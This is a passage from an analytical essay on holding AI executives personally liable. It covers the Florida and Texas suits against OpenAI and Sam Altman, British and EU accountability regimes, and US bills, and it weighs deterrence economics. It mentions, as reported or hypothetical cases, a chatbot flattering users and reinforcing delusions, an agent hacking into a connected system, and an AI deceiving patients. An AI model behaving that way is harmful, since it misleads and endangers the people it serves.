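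Florida would also have to prove causation. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous", and the complaint links this to users who died. But the admission concerned an update from late April 2025, nearly a year after the model's launch. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose case is prominent in the complaint, had died about two weeks before the update. The model may have flattered users well before then, but the state would still need to show that longer testing in 2024 would have revealed the behavior that harmed users.

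Far more of the complaint is about Altman's character. It devotes 31 paragraphs to his career and honesty, including disputes at a startup he sold in 2012, and takes much of this from The New Yorker's profile. A few of these paragraphs concern safety. One alleges that in December 2022 he assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them. Another alleges that in 2023 he said OpenAI's lawyers had told him a model didn't need a safety review, and that the general counsel was "confused" about where he had got that idea. Unlike the startup disputes, which can't show anything about ChatGPT, allegations like these could help show what he knew about OpenAI's safety process.

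Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". The company has set out its defence on some of the same facts in a separate suit, brought by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a shield.

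### What a wilful violation could cost

Florida's consumer protection act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and it treats a violation as wilful if the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. An executive who never saw a warning might therefore still have to pay if a reasonable executive would have known of the danger.

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. The complaint says that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida. If a court found that OpenAI had unlawfully collected data from 20,000 of them and counted each child as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. If the court instead found three deceptive advertising campaigns and counted each one once, the maximum would be $30,000. Judges can also set a penalty far below the maximum.

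Altman would owe a penalty only for violations he took part in, and OpenAI might be able to reimburse him if he acted in good faith. The penalty would go to the state, so families would have to recover their losses through damages.

### From federal court back to Highlands County

During the case's first summer, the parties disputed which court should hear it. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that Florida wanted the case returned to the state court in Highlands County. The state had prepared for this dispute by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. In September a federal judge sent the case back, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling didn't address whether Altman had done anything wrong.

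On September 28, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. This is the latest reported step in the case (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Florida is also separately investigating OpenAI, and Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, says the state has expanded that investigation to look at possible criminal charges.

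Altman lives in California, so he could also object, as the founders of Character.AI did, that the court lacks jurisdiction over him. Florida seems to have anticipated this, because it alleges that he personally took part in conduct that reached the state. That would give the court jurisdiction without treating him as the company's alter ego. Garcia conceded that she could not rely on that kind of argument, so her case never tested it.

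### Texas follows

On October 23, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices law and the other under its law on children's online safety. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check users' ages and that the paid version asks for an age but doesn't verify it. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each deceptive practice, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors, and a requirement that OpenAI get approval from an independent evaluator before releasing any new model to Texans.

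The petition opens with a 2015 remark it attributes to Altman, that AI will probably end the world but there will be "great companies" in the meantime. Like his other general warnings, the remark is weak evidence about a particular product, and ChatGPT came out seven years later. Texas will need evidence about what he knew and decided when the company built the chatbot.

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the suit. When eight other states sued the company earlier in October, it said it had built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

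The Florida and Texas suits against the same man have a common source, so they are not independent judgements that he is at fault. Both attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", and Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's press release repeats a long sentence from Florida's complaint almost word for word. The same private lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both states.

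### The families who sued first

The states took many of their examples from families who had already sued. Adam Raine's parents filed suit against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son's suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and helped him plan his death, and that Altman had rushed GPT-4o to market over the objections of safety staff. Their claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

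OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the product in breach of its terms, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The company's defence would also protect Altman, because he can't be liable for causing a death that the product didn't cause.

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California against OpenAI and Altman. Four were over suicides, and three were for people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or breakdowns. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, also sued in California, naming OpenAI, Microsoft and Altman. It alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's belief that she was plotting against him, and that Altman had personally overridden safety objections.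 OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

These suits make roughly the same accusation about the GPT-4o launch, so evidence about that decision could help or hurt Altman in all of them. A suit by the province of British Columbia makes a different accusation. Bot Mutiny reports that the province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by telling police how the attacker had used ChatGPT. Who set the launch date matters less in that case than who decided whether to call the police, and Altman may have had no part in that decision.

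### What a plaintiff gains by naming a person

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have little financial reason to add Altman as a defendant. Florida's complaint values the company at more than $850 billion, so OpenAI can pay any likely judgment. Garcia had a better financial reason to name the founders of Character.AI. If the Google deal had left Character.AI a shell, as she alleged, a judgment against the company alone might have been worth little. But she was also suing Google, which could easily have paid.

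Getting testimony is a stronger reason to name an executive. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule in 2021 that lets senior corporate officers resist questioning under oath if they swear that they have no unique personal knowledge of the dispute. Altman would find this much harder to swear to when the dispute is about whether he overruled his own safety staff. Plaintiffs could make the same argument without suing him, but a defendant also has to answer written questions and hand over documents. Evidence from one case can also be used in another. For example, Florida quotes testimony from Musk's suit in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, described a "toxic culture of lying" at the company.

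Naming an executive may also press a company to settle. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that Florida sued weeks before OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, when a claim that its chief executive had ignored safety warnings would be especially unwelcome. But naming an executive can also make a settlement less likely, because an executive who settles may appear to concede personal fault. Some would rather have the company keep fighting the case, particularly when it is paying the lawyers.

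Suing Altman personally adds little to the orders the states want. Only the company can check users' ages or submit its models to an outside evaluator. An injunction against a company also generally binds its officers once they know about it. An order against Altman by name would matter mainly if he left OpenAI and started another AI company.

The remaining reason to name an executive is publicity. Uthmeier told reporters that he had filed a "monumental civil lawsuit against Sam Altman and ChatGPT", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. He mentioned Altman and the product but not OpenAI, which is the defendant in all ten counts. Families may also want publicity, to warn other parents, and a lawsuit against a famous person is more likely to make the news.

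### Attorneys general and elections

Voters elect the attorneys general of Florida and Texas, so both officials can gain politically from suing someone famous. Suspicion of a political motive is strongest in Texas, where Paxton, the Republican nominee for the U.S. Senate, filed suit eleven days before the election. Klibanoff reports that Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, has drawn criticism for letting people make fake pornographic images, including of children. California opened an investigation, but Texas had taken no action against Musk.

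Paxton can reply that he regularly sues technology companies. *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, describes suits against Netflix and Meta within a few days of each other in May. The families' suits also support him, because they accused Altman of rushing GPT-4o well before either state did, and the parents of a teenager who died were not seeking office.

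An attorney general can use a famous name to get attention without suing that person. In an August press release, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to "OpenAI, led by Sam Altman" over the break-in at Hugging Face, although the subpoena was for the company. California sued over the same incident without naming any executive. Naming Altman as a defendant was therefore a choice, and political advantage is plausibly part of the reason, at least in Texas.

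Even if Paxton sued for political gain, the accusation could still be true, and a court can find out whether Altman overruled his safety staff. The motive matters more to how the cases end, because an official who wants headlines gets most of them on the day of filing and may later accept a settlement that drops Altman before anyone has questioned him about the launch. If Florida and Texas are serious about holding him personally responsible, they will insist on his testimony and on the internal messages from the spring of 2024.

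### Changes to the chatbots

Both companies made their products safer for children after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their suit. Florida argues in its complaint that the controls are inadequate because they work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's, and even then alert parents only in "limited situations". In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

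The lawsuits probably contributed, but they were not the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies in September 2025 about how their chatbots affect children. Senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction. Some changes came before the suits. The Character.AI app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

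These changes are even harder to attribute to the claims against individuals. Shazeer and De Freitas had returned to Google more than a year before Character.AI restricted minors, so the people Garcia had sued personally did not make that decision. Altman was a defendant and still ran OpenAI when it introduced parental controls, and the claim against him may have added urgency. But the Raines had also sued the company, which had good reason to act even if they had never named him.

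## Laws and bills that put duties on named executives

Florida and Texas will need testimony and old messages to find out whether Sam Altman overruled his safety staff, partly because no law in 2024 required OpenAI to record who made the final decision on a launch. A senior manager regime establishes who is responsible in advance by requiring a company to assign each important duty to a named executive, who is accountable if something goes wrong. Britain has applied one to its banks since 2016, and some technology executives can face prison under newer British laws. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly put duties on companies rather than on named executives.

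### How British banks assign responsibility

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime that followed makes both excuses harder to use.

Before a bank can hire a chief risk officer, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must approve the candidate. The bank sends these regulators a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will manage. It must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document showing who holds each senior post, who reports to whom and how their duties fit together. The regulators publish a list of duties that the bank must assign to someone, such as responsibility for its defences against financial crime. A bank that leaves one of these duties unassigned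 breaks the rules, even if no harm results.

If the bank later breaks another rule, the regulators can take action against the manager responsible for that part of the business. They must prove that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that post could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but reversed this before the duty took effect.

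Fines have no upper limit, and the regulators can ban a manager from the industry. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their managers or to insure against them, two protections that American executives usually have. Separately, a senior manager commits a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison if they know a decision could make the bank fail, their conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and the bank then fails.

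The case closest to AI began in 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new computer platform and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule with a similar test, because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its technology supplier properly. An executive who accepts a vendor's assurances about an AI agent could make the same mistake.

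### Answering to Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies part of this idea to social media and search companies. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to make sure it complies with the demand. The company must tell that person they have been named and explain what could happen to them.

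If the company then ignores the demand, gives false information or destroys records, the named manager also commits a crime unless they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The *Online Safety Act 2023* also provides defences for a manager who had only just taken the post or never knew the company had named them. These offences carry a maximum sentence of two years. The company itself can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

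These offences cover how a company answers its regulator, not the harm its product does. A named manager who honestly tells Ofcom that the platform is dangerous has complied. Even so, a rule like this could have made a difference in the warehouse case, where the regulator had the power to demand test results but never used it. If the regulator had demanded them, and a manager could have gone to prison for withholding them, the developer would probably have handed over the results of the test in which an agent broke into a connected system.

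### Intimate images and AI services

Parliament went further in April 2026 with the Crime and Policing Act, which requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report that someone shared it without consent. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that executives could personally face prison or fines if, without a reasonable excuse, they fail to remove such images.

One late removal is not enough for a prosecution. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the recipient of a formal decision from Ofcom commits the crime by disobeying it. The recipient will usually be the company. Prosecutors would presumably reach its executives under an existing rule that makes officers liable for offences their company commits with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. An executive should therefore have had a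 clear warning before any prosecution.

The right executive may be hard to bring to court. A lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) expects criminal liability to speed up compliance, but points out that many of the decision-makers are outside the UK. Prosecutors may then be tempted to charge whichever manager works in London.

Parts of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* apply directly to AI. The Act bans making or supplying tools designed to produce sexual images of children or fake intimate images of adults. The ban covers individuals as well as companies, so prosecutors wouldn't need a special rule to charge a founder who built such a tool. The Act's official text still marks the offence on child abuse image generators as not yet in force. It is also an offence under the Act to run an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. Executives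 are liable if their company commits this offence with their consent or connivance, according to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026).

Ordinary chatbots are mostly outside these rules. Osborne Clarke describes a loophole for chatbots that talk only to their user, don't search several websites and don't generate pornography. Ministers can now close it by regulation and must report on their progress by December 31, 2026, according to Winston Taylor. If they also extend Ofcom's powers, Ofcom could require an AI developer to name a manager. Members of Parliament backed liability for executives over intimate images, but in the same debate they rejected a more drastic proposal to criminalize developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

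The Act also makes companies guilty of their senior managers' crimes, so Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* advises boards to identify which posts count as senior and document how much authority each has. A company that does this will have something like a bank's responsibilities map, but it may be tempted to describe everyone's authority as narrowly as possible.

### AI laws that stop at the company

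The EU's AI Act puts its duties on deployers and on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Either can be an individual, so a regulator could fine a programmer who works alone and sells a system. But the Act contains no penalty for an executive whose company breaks it. The company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

Two provisions still resemble parts of a senior manager regime. The provider of a high-risk system must have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A deployer must assign human oversight of such a system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under this rule, a company couldn't have an employee approve actions they had no means of checking. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models also asks developers to assign responsibility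 for serious risks across the organization and to provide enough resources to manage them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Only these developers face the law's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million for each violation. The law creates no personal penalty for executives, but it makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a risk. The company must give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report them, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive it.

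New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance but set no penalties for those staff. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

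### Prison in the speech, developers in the bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, comes closer than any other American proposal to threatening executives. It would amend the main US hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of the bill's two tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil suits.

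Murphy argued that executives could go to jail, but the main provisions name operators and developers and assign no duty to any particular job. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive committed the offence or helped the company commit it. At a hearing the day before, Hawley said that "the people who made it" should be responsible for a reckless product, which could mean anyone from the chief executive to a junior engineer. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation to that hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was working with Congress on safety laws (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

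Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act doesn't name an executive either. It would make developers pay even when they took reasonable care. Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026) gives its full name, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help the warehouse company, which never had a contract with the developer. Because liability wouldn't depend on fault, it wouldn't matter what the chief executive had read.

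Most other federal proposals also concentrate on companies:

- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would require outside audits of large developers and penalize those that don't comply (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down dangerous systems and fine companies up to $20 million a day (Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*).
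- A draft from Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue developers, and its definition of a person includes any individual, according to the text on congress.wiki. That definition might cover someone who builds a product alone, but it doesn't make an employee the developer of a company's product.

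No account of these bills mentions a safety certification signed by a chief executive. Senator Ed Markey's package includes a certification, but the Federal Communications Commission would issue it to data centers (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*). An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but its sponsors removed the perjury clause before the final vote. A privacy bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in 2019, which Congress never passed, would have allowed up to 20 years in prison for chief executives who certified false reports.

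### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments, including layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mollenkamp.

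Executives signed the accord, but its text makes "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely and sets no penalty for a company or a person. In October the administration's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but Insurance Journal's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) describes the possible consequences as unspecified. Internal controls alone might not have prevented the break-in at the warehouse, because the developer already had a safety team, which wrote an accurate warning but had no power to stop the release. An outside auditor would help more if they saw the warning and reported to the board.

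The table shows where the main instruments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who is liable | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK banking regime | In force | Approved senior managers | Not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area | Unlimited fine and a ban; seven years in prison if a decision makes the bank fail |
| Online Safety Act, information offences | In force | The company and its named manager | Ignoring or deceiving Ofcom | Two years in prison for the manager |
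| Crime and Policing Act, intimate images | Law since April 2026 | The company and, in some cases, its executives | Disobeying an Ofcom decision | Prison or a fine for executives |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Providers and deployers | Breaking the Act | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Large developers | Breaking reporting duties or their own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
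| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Large developers | Similar failures | $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Developers and operators; executives only if prosecutors can tie them to the offence | Hacking by AI agents | Criminal penalties; Murphy mentions jail |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developers | Harm by their agents, even without fault | Damages |
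| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nobody | – | None |

### Which post, and how much fault

The chief executive has the most control over a company but may know little about any particular test, while the head of safety knows far more but often can't stop a release. A law that names only one of them therefore misses either knowledge or control. British banking rules instead assign different duties to different posts, one of which is always the chief executive.

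Deciding how much fault to require is harder. A law that punishes only executives who knew of a danger gives executives a reason to avoid finding out, for example by telling the safety team to stop sending memos. A negligence standard would cover executives who do this, but prison is a harsh penalty for carelessness. The banking regime handles this sensibly by requiring no proof of knowledge for fines and limiting its prison offence to managers who were aware of the risk. The Online Safety Act is stricter, because a manager could go to prison for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company from deceiving Ofcom, even without knowing about the deception. Requiring "all" reasonable steps is demanding, since in hindsight somebody could nearly always have taken one more. The "should have known" test in Hawley and Murphy's bill raises the same worry about criminal charges for developers.

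Both British regimes require the authorities to prove the manager's failure. That seems clearly right for a criminal charge, but there is a decent case for making executives prove what they did when the penalty is civil, because they hold the records. A better solution may be to require the records in advance, so that it matters less who has the burden of proof.

### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

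A company that must name a responsible executive may choose someone expendable. When the criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a book published in 1984, some told him about a post they called the "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The company arranged its lines of responsibility so that blame would fall on the person in that post. After some years of loyal service, he could expect to move to a safer vice-presidency.

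In this bargain, the vice-president gets a senior job, and the chief executive keeps control of the business with much less personal risk. The public loses because the company has deliberately created a moral crumple zone, in which the threat of punishment falls on an employee who can't make the product safer.

An AI developer could create the same post with good intentions. It might naturally name its head of safety as the person responsible for safety, which in the warehouse case would mean punishing the person who wrote the warning. A foreign company might name its most senior manager in Britain, who may have no authority over engineers in California. According to Winston Taylor, Britain's new rules on online weapons sales require platforms to appoint a content manager as a contact point for the police. A company could easily give that title to somebody junior.

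Approval in advance is the strongest protection against a company naming a scapegoat. Regulators examine a bank's candidate and can check the responsibilities map to see whether the post has real power. The FCA also requires that the officer who handles reports of money laundering have enough authority, independence, resources and information for the job. The Online Safety Act offers weaker protection. The named manager should be in a position to ensure compliance, but the company decides who that is, and Ofcom doesn't approve the choice.

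A reasonable steps test, like the "powerless" defense in *Park*, protects an executive who had no authority, because there were few steps they could take. If the law names nobody else, a company can protect everyone by naming an executive without power. The law therefore needs a fallback that returns the duty to the chief executive when the named person is a figurehead.

### A model clause for the warehouse case

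A clause that combined these protections might have four parts:

1. The developer names an executive who can stop any release and who controls the safety budget. The regulator must approve the choice. If that person lacks these powers in practice, the duty falls on the chief executive.
2. Safety staff send their findings on each release directly to the named executive and the board. The executive signs a written answer to every serious finding before the release.
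3. If the agent then breaks into somebody's computers, the regulator can fine the executive by proving that they didn't take the steps a person in that post could reasonably have taken. The developer may not pay the fine or insure against it.
4. Anyone who knowingly conceals a finding, orders staff to stop reporting or signs a false answer commits a crime.

The duty would fall on the developer's chief executive, because they control the release date and the safety budget. If the developer named its head of safety instead, the regulator should refuse, and the duty would return to the chief executive.

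If the chief executive reads the memo and releases the agent on schedule, they have not committed a crime, but they must explain the decision in writing. If they write that a delay would lose the company market share, the regulator has most of the evidence it needs for a fine. If they write that researchers had fixed the flaw and repeated the test, they have probably taken reasonable steps, even if the fix later failed.

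If a middle manager intercepts the memo, that manager commits the crime. The chief executive would probably avoid a fine, but only if nothing looked wrong. A release file with no safety findings should make an executive ask where they are.

Under the fourth part, a chief executive who tells the safety team to stop sending memos commits an offence by giving that order, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the executive suspected. Under current law, it is hard to distinguish this executive from one whom nobody told about the team's findings. Because the findings must also go to the board, people outside the chief executive's control could see if they suddenly stopped.

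The clause could still fail. An executive might sign a hundred bland answers without thinking, and safety staff who know that their findings could lead to a fine may come under pressure to soften them. The regulator would need people who can judge whether an answer makes technical sense. The clause also leaves out the wholesaler, whose managers switched off the approval step. A furniture company could reasonably be required to record who turned off a safety control and why, though it shouldn't need a regulator's permission to appoint a manager.

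## Whether personal liability makes AI companies safer

Fining an executive under a clause like this one might be fair, but it makes AI safer only if the prospect of a fine changes how executives run their companies. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Penalties on companies alone deter too little.
2. The executive can reduce the risk.
3. The penalty reaches the executive, and the company doesn't absorb it.
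4. The executive responds by taking more care, and not by hiding problems, producing paperwork or leaving.

### An investor and an economist in favor

Giorgos Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and says that his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies should lose sleep too. He writes that a company can use a checklist to decide what to test, but personal liability makes its leaders worry about what the list leaves out. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release a seriously risky system, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

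Tsetis discloses that he invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. This makes his proposal more credible, because it would threaten the people who run companies he partly owns. But it would probably cost investors less than making the companies themselves pay much more. He exaggerates when he writes that nothing yet holds these leaders personally accountable, since an officer who takes part in a wrongful act is already liable for it.

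His experience also doesn't quite match his proposal. Food and drug law covers supplements, and under *Park* courts can convict an officer who never knew about a violation. That gives the head of a supplement company a reason to look for violations. His proposal for AI targets only leaders who knew of a danger, so it doesn't give them the same reason to look for one.

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for any harm they cause and that their leaders should face possible prison if they push ahead without the necessary safeguards. He compares these leaders to drunk drivers, who are jailed because they greatly increase the chance of an accident. He sets extinction aside and focuses on more likely disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls. He also distrusts the federal officials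 who would oversee any new regulation, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. The Real News Network introduces Baker as the creator of the AI Bubble Monitor, and as a skeptic of the AI boom, he probably sees less to lose if liability slows it.

The comparison with drunk driving is imperfect because legislators have set a blood alcohol limit, so drivers can know when they are breaking the law, but there is no agreed equivalent for releasing an AI system.

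### Objections from people who also want AI companies to pay

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993), the economists Polinsky and Shavell mostly favor penalties on individuals, but they warn that courts make mistakes. Employees who could be punished even though they were careful may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile work. For example, an AI executive might hold back a useful diagnostic program because a single missed tumor could lead to a personal lawsuit.

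Punishment without fault also strikes many people as unjust. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, proposes that the law treat whatever an AI system does as the act of the company deploying it, even in criminal cases. One reader replied that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills of anyone it bites, but that treating the owner as the biter would be "frankly deranged". The essay is about companies, and its author expects fines, not prison. The reader's complaint would be much stronger against a rule that sent an executive to prison for something nobody at the company intended.

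Another reader pointed out that any rule based on fault gives a company a reason not to gather evidence of a risk if that evidence can later prove that it was negligent. Making the company pay regardless of fault removes this reason.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that current law may leave no one liable for a rogue agent, also prefers to hold the company strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He points out that courts consider only narrow questions in negligence cases, such as whether a driver was speeding before an accident, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Under strict liability, a developer has to consider whether releasing the system at all is worth the harm it may do.

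### When the harm is more than the company can pay

Strict liability works as intended only if the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

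Suppose, for example, that an AI developer can pay at most $20 billion. If it releases an agent on schedule, there is a 2% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Waiting three months would reduce the chance to 0.5% and cost the developer $400 million.

- The delay prevents 1.5% × $50 billion, or $750 million, of expected harm, so it is well worth $400 million.
- The developer saves only 1.5% × $20 billion, or $300 million, in expected payments, so it releases on schedule.

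Doubling the damages a court could award would change nothing, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $20 billion.

This problem matters for catastrophes and small companies, but hardly for a warehouse break-in, whose damage any large developer could easily pay for. A reader of the no-fault essay noticed that anyone deploying an AI system could set up a separate company just to hold the risk, so even a rich owner might have little to lose.

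Few executives have billions of dollars to hand over, so personal liability doesn't provide the missing money. It does penalize the person who makes the decision, and the threat of prison can frighten people who have nothing left to lose financially. Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies but notes that they are costly for society.

Compulsory insurance, another of Shavell's remedies, leads companies to take proper care if insurers can see how careful each one is and charge accordingly, but it makes them less careful if insurers can't. AI developers are hard to inspect, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI claims. Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep out companies that couldn't pay for an accident. It would also keep out some that could easily afford the average cost of their accidents, which is much lower than the cost of the worst one.

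Weil would instead make companies pay extra for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives patients into joining a drug trial and some suffer serious side effects. Weil thinks a court should add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that such a system might have caused. By his estimate, if there are 1,000 near misses like this for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times as large as those a company can insure against. If there are only ten, the damages probably won't be enough. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide their near misses.

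Tsetis complains that penalties on companies are often a tiny fraction of their revenue, but that alone doesn't make them too small. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a company that pays for all the harm it does has the right incentive however rich it is. If it escapes liability three times out of four, the penalty should be four times the harm. When fines are too low, that is mainly a reason to raise them.

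Penalties on companies can also deter more than their size suggests. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied the US workplace safety regulator's practice of issuing press releases about fines above a cutoff. The press releases named companies, not executives. The study compared areas around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff, and found that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 inspections would have. The effect may not carry over to AI, because workplace hazards such as unguarded machines are familiar and easy to fix, unlike the flaws in an AI agent.

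### Why a company can't discipline its own staff enough

Polinsky and Shavell's main argument for punishing individuals applies even when a company can pay for all the harm it causes. The company wants its staff to be careful, but the worst it can usually do to a careless employee is fire them.

In one example, an employee's work has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm if the employee is careless, and a 1% chance if the employee is careful. Care therefore prevents $15,000 of expected harm and takes effort that the employee values at $2,000. After an accident, the company can withhold the employee's pay, which is about $32,000. Reducing the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points is worth about $970 to the employee, less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee is careless.

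Now suppose the government also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise the employee's pay slightly to make up for the risk, so an accident would cost the employee about $133,000. Being careful is then worth $4,000 to the employee, who therefore takes care. The company's total cost per employee, including its expected liability, falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it pays higher wages. By this reasoning, shareholders should welcome fines on their own managers.

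The argument for personal liability applies best to a hired chief executive, who can leave after a disaster and find another well-paid job. A founder who owns a large share of the company already loses a fortune if it has to pay billions. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even top executives were worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies, but the founders of today's AI companies are generally richer than that.

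By the same arithmetic, the wording of the rule seems to matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose the three-month delay would cost the developer's chief executive $5 million in pay, and the executive cares only about money.

| When the executive pays a fine | Chance of a fine without the delay | Chance with the delay | Smallest fine that makes the delay worthwhile |
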